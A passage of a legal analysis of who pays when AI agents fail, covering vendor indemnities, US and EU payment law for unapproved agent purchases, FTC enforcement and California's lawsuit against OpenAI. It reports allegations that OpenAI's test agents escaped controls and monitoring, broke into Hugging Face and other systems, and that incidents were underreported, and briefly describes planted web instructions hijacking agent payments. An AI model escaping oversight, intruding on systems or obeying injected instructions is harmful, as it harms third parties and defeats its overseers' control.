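An indemnity may then require the firm to cover the toolmaker's losses. Suppose the customer wins $25,000 from the toolmaker, which has also spent $40,000 on lawyers. If the indemnity covers the claim, the firm owes the toolmaker $65,000. The firm has already lost $75,000 and recovered at most $240, so a bug in the toolmaker's code has now cost the firm at least $139,760.

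The cap doesn't limit what the firm may owe the toolmaker in indemnity, because OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt indemnities from the caps in their business terms. The firm's own claim against the toolmaker is still capped at $240.

Whether an indemnity covers the customer's claim depends on its wording. The indemnity in Anthropic's business terms covers claims related to data that the customer supplied, which arguably include a lawsuit over deleted records. It excludes claims that arise from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law, but not those that arise from carelessness alone. The "as is" clause also makes it harder to call a bug a breach. OpenAI's business indemnity covers claims related to the customer's content, which arguably includes the firm's database.

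Individual users can also have to indemnify a vendor. In ENTRY, if the company whose files the agent copied sued Anthropic for negligence, Anthropic could demand repayment under its US consumer terms from the user, who had only asked for a report. OpenAI demands an indemnity only from businesses and organizations. Broad clauses are common, though. ConductAtlas' *User Must Indemnify Company Entities* counts clauses of this type on 225 of the 343 platforms ConductAtlas tracks, and quotes Perplexity's, which covers "any and all claims" on the grounds listed in the clause.

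Courts are wary of indemnities that make someone else pay for a company's own negligence. California courts generally require clear language before they apply an indemnity to a company's active negligence. Texas is stricter. Since *Ethyl Corporation v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the contract has had to state specifically that the indemnity covers the company's own negligence, so a broad phrase such as "any and all claims" isn't enough. Cursor's terms now use Texas law, so Cursor would have to meet that test before it could make a customer pay for losses caused by one of its bugs.

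### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's US consumer terms make users responsible for all actions. But in its 2026 share filing, Anthropic warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

These statements are consistent. The terms divide losses between Anthropic and its user, but they can't stop the owner of a computer that an agent breaks into from suing Anthropic. Companies also list many risks in share filings because shareholders may sue if an undisclosed risk materializes, so the warning isn't an admission that Anthropic expects to lose.

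Still, a user could quote the filing to argue that the terms are unconscionable. Toolmakers defend their terms partly by arguing that customers knowingly accept the risk. If Anthropic and its lawyers consider the law unsettled, someone buying a $20 subscription probably didn't understand how much risk they were accepting. A judge might reply that the user only had to understand the clause, which is plain enough.

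### Who can guard against a hidden failure?

To defend these limits, toolmakers can argue, as opponents of strict liability do, that customers can back up their own data and that careful customers shouldn't have to pay for careless ones. Users also decide which credentials the agent can reach and whether it works on live data. A price of $20 a month also depends on the limits. If one firm in a thousand lost $75,000 each year, full compensation would cost $75 per firm per year, nearly a third of a $240 annual subscription.

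But in practice, price doesn't track risk closely. Loyal Agents found no substantive difference between the paid and free Gemini plans in how Google's terms divide duties. A customer who wants more protection can't simply pay $75 more for it.

The argument about user control is also much weaker when a promised safeguard fails unnoticed. OpenAI requires users to review their agents' actions, but a user can't review a deletion that the program never shows them. The firm in DELETION could not have learned from any setting that the confirmation step was broken.

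Backups protect against hidden failures, and a firm with a recent copy of its database might have lost $2,000 of work instead of $75,000. But a $240 cap also applies to a firm that backed up its data every night and still lost a day's orders.

Toolmakers also encourage customers to rely on these safeguards. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, presented an update to its Comet agent as ensuring that it acts only with permissions the user has approved, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. The company wanted users to feel more confident about giving the agent complex tasks, and users who do will probably supervise it less closely.

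Courts could reasonably enforce liability caps when a model makes an ordinary mistake but refuse to enforce them when a specific, advertised safeguard fails. *A&M Produce* gives California judges some support for this, though the case concerned a tomato-processing machine and they would have to extend it to software subscriptions. Toolmakers might respond by promising fewer safeguards, but then a careful firm would at least know to keep the agent away from its live database.

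## Unauthorized payments: who bears the cost of a purchase nobody approved

The consumer in PURCHASE has a $900 ticket they didn't want. The seller can probably keep the money, and the toolmaker's terms may cap its liability at $240 or less, so the consumer's remaining option is the bank. Payment law already divides the loss from an unapproved transaction between customer and bank, using fixed amounts and deadlines and mostly without regard to who was careless. These rules could spare the consumer a lawsuit. But legislators wrote them to deal with theft, and an agent that skips a confirmation step is using a card its user gave it.

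### The American rule for bank accounts

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the retail bank trade group Consumer Bankers Association, says the Act gave people the confidence to move from cash and checks to debit cards. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains the detailed rules in Regulation E.

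Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the *access device* (a card, code or other means of accessing the account). Each part of the definition is awkward to apply to a program.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. A person is a human being or an organization, so a program can't be the initiator. If the agent is just the consumer's instrument, the consumer initiated the payment, and it isn't unauthorized even if it surprised them. The consumer's better argument is that the toolmaker initiated it. This is plausible when the agent runs on the toolmaker's servers and sends the order from there, but much less so when it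 works through the consumer's own browser, where the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* supports treating the user as the initiator. That case was about hacking statutes, but a bank's lawyers would cite it.

The consumer has a strong case on actual authority, because the agent had no authority to buy without asking. The seller's reasonable impression that it did doesn't matter, because the definition mentions only actual authority, not apparent authority.

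*No benefit.* A consumer who takes the flight has benefited. A consumer who objects at once and never flies can argue that an unwanted ticket is no benefit, though the bank may reply that the ticket has value and is in the consumer's name. If an agent paid an overdue electricity bill without asking, the consumer would clearly have benefited and would have no claim.

The exclusion for furnishing the access device weakens the consumer's case the most. Under the CFPB's official comment, a consumer who gives the device to someone, such as a family member or co-worker, is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. This liability lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Someone who lends a sister a debit card for groceries can't get money back from the bank if the sister also buys a television. A toolmaker that receives a card number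 so that its agent can shop is in much the same position as the sister.

Lawyers disagree about how firmly this rule applies to agents. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats the matter as largely settled against the user, whether the third party with the credentials is human or AI. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the exclusion's application to AI unclear "at best", but also warns of a "trap" for consumers who share a login or an API key. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, by contrast expects a dramatic increase in what banks owe.

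A consumer might argue that they never furnished the card to anyone because software isn't a person, but this works only if they never handed over the card. The definition also requires a person other than the consumer to have initiated the payment, and if that person is the toolmaker, it usually received the card too. For example, an agent with permission to read email might find a card number in an old receipt, which the toolmaker's server then uses to buy something. The toolmaker has then initiated a payment with a device the consumer never furnished, so Goodwin's reading shouldn't apply.

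When an agent follows instructions planted in a malicious web page, the consumer's protection can depend on how the attacker gets the money. Under another official comment, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who made it got the access device through fraud or robbery. The consumer is therefore protected if the page tricks the agent into revealing a debit card number and the attacker spends the money. If the page instead tricks the agent into paying the attacker directly, the attacker never held the access device, and the bank can argue that the consumer's own tool made the payment.

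### Amounts and deadlines

The consumer's share of an unauthorized payment depends on how quickly they report it. *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the limits and is published in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations.

| When the consumer tells the bank | What the consumer may have to bear |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the device is lost or stolen | Up to $50 |
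| After those two business days | Up to $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | Also any transfers after the 60 days that the bank proves an earlier report would have prevented |

Suppose a woman learns on Monday that someone has stolen her card. The thief spends $300 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she calls the bank on Friday. She would owe $50 for the first two business days plus the $600 that an earlier call would have prevented, but the limit is $500, so she owes $500. If she had called on Wednesday, she would have owed $50.

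The $50 and $500 limits refer to the loss or theft of the device. In PURCHASE, the consumer never lost the card, and nobody stole it. If a court called the purchase unauthorized, a consumer who reported it within 60 days of the statement would arguably owe nothing. So a consumer using a debit card would probably lose either nothing or the full $900, depending almost entirely on whether the exclusion applies.

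The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. It can't make the consumer bear more of the loss for being careless, even if the consumer wrote a PIN on the card. It must generally finish investigating within ten business days, or provisionally return the money if it needs more time.

A consumer who discovers a bad purchase should tell the bank, not just the toolmaker, that the agent may no longer make payments. Under the exclusion's terms, the bank then can't make the consumer pay for later purchases on the ground that the consumer once handed over the card. Businesses don't get these protections, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

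### Credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, and the major card networks voluntarily waive even that. But the test for unauthorized use is harder for consumers to meet than Regulation E's. Use doesn't count as unauthorized if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority".

Apparent authority can override a private limit on how someone may use a card. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot buy fuel with its card, but only for certain flights. He charged about $89,000 for other flights. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held the company responsible because the fuel sellers had no way of knowing about the limit. The seller in PURCHASE likewise did not know that the confirmation was missing. Regulation Z's official comments set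 out nearly the same rule for a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the cardholder gave them.

Whether the cardholder benefited also matters. In *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), which the Consumer Bankers Association cites, a cardholder had accepted $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. A Connecticut appeals court held that he couldn't claim unauthorized use.

Credit cards, unlike debit cards, do offer other grounds for complaint. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that this difference also came up at a bank industry conference in November. Regulation Z lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods or services that the cardholder or their "designee" did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The bank would answer that the agent was the designee and that the airline delivered exactly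 the ticket it sold. That is a decent answer, but the consumer may withhold the disputed $900 while the bank investigates, whereas with a debit card the money has already left the consumer's account.

Many complaints will be about getting the wrong thing rather than about authority. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the examples of a wrong hotel and a wrong designer bag, for which disappointed consumers will seek returns or *chargebacks*. In a chargeback, the bank reverses a payment through the card network's procedure, and the seller can contest the reversal. The networks' rules cover matters such as missing goods and canceled orders, so a seller that delivered the ticket that was ordered, on its usual terms, has a strong defense.

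### Can a bank simply declare that the customer authorized it?

Banks have begun to write contracts that seek to make customers responsible for their AI agents' transactions. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* tells customers that the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes the clause, in force since November 24, which says that an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports similar changes at other major banks.

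Such a clause changes less for consumers than it appears to. If they furnished the access device, Regulation E already puts the loss on them. If they didn't, the clause can't increase their liability, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any waiver of a consumer's rights under it. The clause has more force for business customers, whom it also covers, and it may discourage consumers with valid claims from complaining. California is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

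### Consent in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must prove that the payment was properly authenticated. A record that somebody used the card or banking app doesn't necessarily prove consent.

The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities. The customer has to complain without undue delay and within 13 months. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, and only if somebody used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login. A customer who was fraudulent or grossly negligent, however, bears the whole loss. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are nearly identical, but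 the maximum is £35.

The directive has no equivalent of the American exclusion for a consumer who furnished the access device. A European bank that wants to keep the €900 must therefore argue that the agent's order counted as the customer's consent, or that the customer was grossly negligent in trusting the agent. The directive's example of gross negligence is keeping security codes next to the card, where others can easily find them. Using a well-known agent with its confirmation step switched on is much less careless. The consent argument is less settled, because national rules on legal agents may bind a customer who let software act for them.

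European law also requires banks to confirm most online payments with the customer. The bank must check two separate things, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to a particular amount and payee. Small payments are exempt, as are low-risk ones of up to €500, but a €900 ticket exceeds both limits. So if an agent skipped its own confirmation step, the bank would usually still require one. The customer would see a request on their phone to approve paying €900 to the airline, and if they tapped "yes" without reading it, they would have authorized the payment.

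This safeguard doesn't cover every payment. For instance, it may not apply if the customer has put the airline on a list of trusted payees. But if the bank didn't require the check, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently.

Some agents may pay directly from a bank account instead of by card. A company that initiates such payments for customers as a business needs a license under the directive. When the company is responsible for an unauthorized payment, the bank refunds the customer first, so the customer doesn't have to work out whose software failed. The company must then compensate the bank.

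The EU is replacing the directive with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply without national legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but it doesn't apply yet. It mainly changes the rules on fraud, such as by requiring a bank to refund a customer who was tricked by somebody posing as the bank. That won't help a customer whose agent was made honestly but has a bug. Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants with payment disputes, wrote that as of November 2026 no law in force in the US, EU or UK was written for purchases by agents.

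### What a signed mandate proves

Card networks and technology companies are filling some of this gap with private rules. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, describe new protocols that aim to authenticate a user's consent and let different payment systems work with agents.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, relies on *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. A user who is present signs a mandate for the exact items and price in a cart. A user who will be away signs one in advance that sets conditions, such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy when an offer meets them. The card network and the bank receive a further mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

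Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token in place of the card number. The token works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder has set, so a bank can recognize the agent's purchases. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent adds a digital signature to its messages so that an online store can distinguish it from a malicious bot.

When a customer disputes a purchase, these records become evidence in the ordinary chargeback process. Chargeflow advises merchants to keep a signed consent record for every agent order. Private rules like these can add to a consumer's protections but can't remove those in Regulation E.

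A valid signature proves that a certain key signed a certain text and that nobody has altered the text since. It doesn't prove that the user read the text or that it matches what they asked for, and it provides little evidence of whether the agent chose well. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) makes this last point in its subtitle, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." For example, a mandate to buy any flight to Denver for under $900 permits the agent to buy one with a nine-hour layover.

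A bug's effect on the mandate depends on who controls the signing key. If only the user's fingerprint can unlock it, the agent can't buy the ticket when the confirmation screen fails to appear, because it has no signature. If the toolmaker's software can sign without the user, the bug that skips the confirmation may also produce a correctly signed mandate. A faulty screen could even show the user $90 while sending a mandate for $900 to be signed, which would produce a real signature for an amount the user never approved.

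A false mandate leaves the consumer worse off than no mandate. The bank will offer it as proof of authorization, and the consumer will need the toolmaker's logs to show that the confirmation never appeared. In Europe, the bank can't treat the record as conclusive. In the United States, disproving the mandate shows that the agent lacked actual authority, but a consumer who furnished the card still faces the exclusion. The loss then falls on the consumer unless the toolmaker pays or the network's rules reverse the charge. The toolmaker is the obvious party to cover the loss, because the seller and the bank both relied on a record they couldn't check, but neither Regulation E nor Regulation Z requires it to.

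### The same ticket, paid for in three ways

In this example, the consumer gave the agent the means of payment, complained the next day and never took the flight. The European ticket costs €900.

| Means of payment | If the payment is authorized or an exclusion applies | If the customer is protected | More likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | $900 | $0 | $900 |
| US credit card | $900 | $0 to $50 | $900, unless a billing dispute succeeds |
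| European account, with no approval through the bank | €900 | €0 | €0 |

The European customer's loss becomes €900 if they approved the payment on their phone. An American consumer who bears the $900 can still seek compensation from the toolmaker. If the toolmaker's liability is capped at $240, the consumer's final loss is $660, and if it is capped at $120, the loss is $780. The Federal Trade Commission has treated charges without consent as unfair in cases about in-app purchases, but those cases were against vendors, not banks.

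### Should a bank pay for a tool it didn't choose?

In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association found that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no guidance on agents in consumer payments and showed no sign of doing so soon. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), the Federal Reserve's guide to Regulation E, explains the general rules on consumer liability. In June 2026, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois questioned whether the law was clear enough on payments that go wrong because of an agent (quoted in Bank Policy Institute, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

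British authorities have also held back from legislating. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026), in April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described existing regulation as flexible and asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to identify the risks.

Banks object to paying because they didn't choose the agent, can't repair it and often can't see what the customer told it to do. Several have responded by keeping agents out. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America will keep its limits until it has protocols for deciding who is liable, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Citi bars outside agents from logging in, and JPMorgan Chase said it would block them too. Banks also have a commercial motive, since an agent could move idle deposits to an account that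 pays more interest.

The problem still seems small. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said his company had not often needed to block agents, and Morgan Stanley had no evidence of rogue agents on its platforms (Barmann, 2026, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*). The rule would therefore be easier to settle now than after millions of disputes depend on it.

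The National Consumer Law Center answered a similar objection in the debate over scams on Zelle, a bank-owned payment service. It argued that banks design the payment system and will make it safer if they have to bear more of its losses. Applied to agents, the argument is that a consumer can't fix the software either and is much less able than a bank to absorb a $900 loss. A bank can spot the same bug across thousands of accounts, block the agent and demand money from its maker. The banks' objection is also weaker where a bank has approved a token for a particular agent, because the bank then had some choice about the tool.

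But if the bank always had to pay and couldn't recover the money from the toolmaker, all its customers would pay for bugs in software that many of them don't use, and the toolmaker would have less reason to fix them. At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. The European rule for licensed payment companies shows how to do that without making the customer wait, since the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company responsible.

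## Unfair and deceptive practices: what regulators can require of vendors

The consumer in PURCHASE may get nothing from the bank and at most $240 from the toolmaker. But a liability cap binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't bind regulators. Consumer protection agencies can sue a toolmaker in their own name, make it change its product and sometimes make it refund customers. They rarely have to prove that anyone at the company meant to do wrong, so a toolmaker can't defeat their claims just by showing that its agent malfunctioned.

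### The two tests in section 5

In the United States, the main agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Unfairness and deception are separate tests, and a vendor breaks the law if its conduct is either unfair or deceptive.

A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC set out this test in 1983, and courts have adopted it. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone. If a toolmaker advertises that its agent always asks before it buys, and ships a version that sometimes doesn't, the advertisement is false, and the claim is likely to affect whether consumers give the agent a card number. A warning in the terms of service that actions may not work as intended probably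 won't protect the toolmaker, because the FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement leaves.

The toolmaker would answer that its promise was true when made and that a later update broke the feature. In practice, this defense is good enough for a bug that lasts four days, because the FTC may sue only when that serves the public interest and has little reason to pursue a short accident. The defense is much weaker if staff know about the bug, as Cursor's staff did in the Plan Mode threads, and the company keeps advertising the feature without a warning.

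Under a test Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

PURCHASE fits these conditions well if the bug affects enough people. An unwanted $900 charge is a real loss, and small losses count too when many people suffer them. In *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), a pest control company had promised customers a fixed annual fee for life and then raised it. It collected more than $7 million from about 207,000 people, or roughly $34 each, and a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that this was unfair. The consumer in PURCHASE couldn't have avoided the charge because the confirmation step they relied on failed without any sign. Some people like the convenience of an agent that buys without asking, but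 that was no benefit to this consumer, who had chosen one that asks.

A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise, and the victims need not be its customers. Neovi ran a website where anyone could create a check on a bank account by claiming to own it, and swindlers used it to draw on other people's accounts. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that Neovi had itself caused the injury by building and continuing to run a system with an obvious flaw. An agent that uses any credential it finds, as in ENTRY, has a similar flaw. The toolmaker could reply that its agent had done this once, while Neovi had received many complaints.

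The FTC needs evidence of harm to prove unfairness. In 2017 it accused D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, of advertising good security and delivering poor security. A federal judge in California let most of the deception claims continue but dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone whose device had been hacked. A company whose tool has a broken confirmation step but no known victims is therefore more exposed to a deception claim than to an unfairness claim.

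### Apple, Google, Amazon and the children's games

The nearest precedent for an agent that makes purchases without the user's approval is in-app purchases by children. Around 2011, Apple, Google and Amazon began letting people buy things inside apps, including virtual goods in games that were free to download. Children tapped on these goods while playing, and the companies charged their parents.

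When a parent typed a password to approve one purchase from Apple, the child could make more purchases without it for fifteen minutes. According to the FTC, Apple didn't tell parents this. Google at first required no password, and later required one that allowed purchases for thirty minutes. Both companies settled in 2014. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million, and both had to obtain an account holder's express, informed consent before charging for such purchases.

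Amazon fought the FTC in court and lost in April 2016, when Judge John Coughenour of the federal court in Seattle found its billing practices unfair. He counted both the charges and the time parents spent pursuing refunds as injury. He found that parents could not reasonably have avoided the charges because people who download a free app don't expect it to charge them. He rejected Amazon's arguments that its quick checkout was convenient and its refunds were generous. He also refused to let Amazon pay refunds in gift cards, which customers would have had to spend at Amazon. When the litigation ended in 2017, more than $70 million in charges were eligible for refunds.

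The FTC's case against Amazon was about the company's conduct in designing a checkout that could take money without the account holder's agreement. The payment rules treat consumers who hand over a card harshly, but this didn't help Amazon, even though a parent who gives a child a tablet with a stored card has arguably handed one over. A toolmaker that controls the confirmation step is in much the same position as Amazon.

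The analogy has weaknesses, though. The three companies chose their designs and took a share of each sale, while the toolmaker in PURCHASE wanted the confirmation to appear and probably earned nothing from the ticket. A court can find a practice unfair without a bad motive, but a motive makes the finding easier. The companies also held the customers' money and could return it. In PURCHASE the airline has the $900, so the toolmaker would have to pay the refund from its own funds.

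Joshua Wright, an FTC commissioner at the time, dissented from the Apple settlement. He argued that only a tiny fraction of Apple's customers had suffered unwanted charges and that the FTC had not properly weighed their losses against the convenience for everyone else. That is a sensible objection to adding more prompts for every user, but it is much weaker when a program doesn't show a prompt the user asked for.

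### What the FTC's chairman thinks of "rogue" AI

FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that agents act on their own. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he criticized human-like language about agents as a way for companies to escape liability for results they had caused. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan quotes the remark in *A view from DC* and calls it the clearest statement on the subject so far from the Trump administration. Ferguson also wanted to try existing laws before writing new ones.

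A senior FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The official said Ferguson had been concerned about the companies before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This is consistent with Capelouto and Gold (2026), *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, which reports that the inquiry began earlier in the year.

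In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that each demand runs to more than fifty pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Those details come from a single unnamed person. If they are right, the request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, which would require comparing what the companies promised with what happened. The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

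Ferguson sounded quite different in 2024, when the FTC, under Lina Khan, brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers can't avoid, and that punishing a company because others could misuse a general-purpose tool would discourage innovation. By the end of 2025 he was chairman, and the FTC had withdrawn the order against Rytr.

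The chairman wanted to give the AI industry room to realize its potential, and he is now demanding thousands of documents from it. These positions are compatible if he treats actual harm differently from possible harm, though they could also be read as a reversal. Nobody in the Rytr case had to show that a fake review had deceived a shopper, while Hugging Face suffered an actual break-in. Rytr's customers also chose what to write, whereas OpenAI ran its own agents in its own test.

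The positions are harder to reconcile for a company that sells agents to the public. In ENTRY, the toolmaker supplied a general-purpose tool, as Rytr did, and somebody else used it. Ferguson's remark about tools doesn't resolve the case, because he was talking about a tool that does what someone tells it to do. The user asked for a report, and nobody told the agent to break into a server. Ferguson's Rytr dissent would protect the toolmaker until somebody got hurt, but it leaves open how much the toolmaker must do afterward.

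DELETION and PURCHASE are easier cases because the toolmaker made a specific promise and the customer lost money when that promise was broken. Ferguson could have brought both cases even under the views he held in 2024.

### What an order can demand

When the FTC wins or settles a case, it usually obtains an order that lasts years, often twenty. The order against Apple specified what consent the company had to obtain and when. An order against the toolmaker in PURCHASE might require it to obtain approval before every purchase, test the approval step before each update, warn customers within a day or two of finding a fault, and keep records that an outside auditor can check.

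Ferguson is particularly interested in records. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him as saying that "audit trails tell the real story" and concludes that this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced. That conclusion goes too far, because a chairman's remark at a conference is not binding. But a company under investigation will find it very hard to defend itself without such logs.

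An FTC order also has to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to have a reasonable data security program, because no judge could tell what would violate it. The FTC can therefore regulate a confirmation step much more easily than a model's judgment, because an order requiring an agent to ask before every purchase is specific enough, while one requiring a vendor to prevent its agent from behaving badly very likely isn't.

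Companies can take on further duties by making promises. Leading AI developers agreed to voluntary safety standards at the White House on September 29. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce those commitments. He is probably right about public promises, because the FTC can bring a deception case against a company that breaks a promise to its customers.

### California v. OpenAI

California went to court before the FTC did. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. No judge has ruled on any of his allegations yet.

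OpenAI conceded part of the story in an August 26 report, acknowledging that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards for the tests, then ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. He also writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such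 incidents.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other alleged intrusions. Agents allegedly got into RubyGems, a repository of code that many applications use, and Wikimedia Foundation systems, and took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems. According to the state, some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

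The gap between 80 and 27 is the most striking allegation, but it doesn't prove deception by itself. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the extra incidents may have been trivial. American law doesn't generally oblige a company to publish every failure, so Bonta has to show that OpenAI's silence made something it did say misleading. One candidate is OpenAI's assurance to the public that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, adds his allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities.

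OpenAI's account of how it discovered its loss of control could also matter. According to Bonta, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. That fits poorly with OpenAI's statement in July that its security team had noticed the models' unusual activity.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, so Bonta doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to lie, or that a particular customer believed the company and lost money. Bonta's claim is therefore much easier to prove than that of LASST, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, which has to show its own loss and is relying on a hacking statute that requires knowledge. OpenAI can still argue that its policies described what it aimed to do, and that nobody buys a ChatGPT subscription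 because of how the company runs its research servers. The first argument is stronger, because AI companies advertise their safety work so heavily that they can't easily call it irrelevant to customers.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. A court can order whoever created it to *abate* it, by ending the condition or paying to clean it up. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court extended the idea to lead paint in houses, holding paint companies responsible because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of lawful products.

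Bonta's nuisance claim has a different problem. OpenAI wasn't selling the experimental models, which helps him, but the break-ins harmed particular organizations, and the one at Hugging Face is over. He answers that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its models. Fear of future attacks is a weak basis for a nuisance claim unless he can show that the unsafe testing continues. His unfair competition claim looks considerably stronger.

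Bonta wants court orders to stop the practices and abate the nuisance, restitution of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also mentions monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, penalties and other equitable relief, which does not include damages.

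The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If each of 80 incidents counts once, the two defendants together owe at most $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If each Californian who saw a misleading statement counts, and 100,000 did, the maximum is $500 million. California courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, largely by counting individual brochures and other communications.

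OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He said the company takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office. In the passages Barmann quotes, he doesn't dispute the count of 80. A company can't defend itself against a claim of misleading the public by pointing out that other companies have the same problem, though this might make a judge wonder what safeguards were reasonable at the time.

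The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on September 30, less than seven weeks before he sued, so OpenAI may well say it needed more time.

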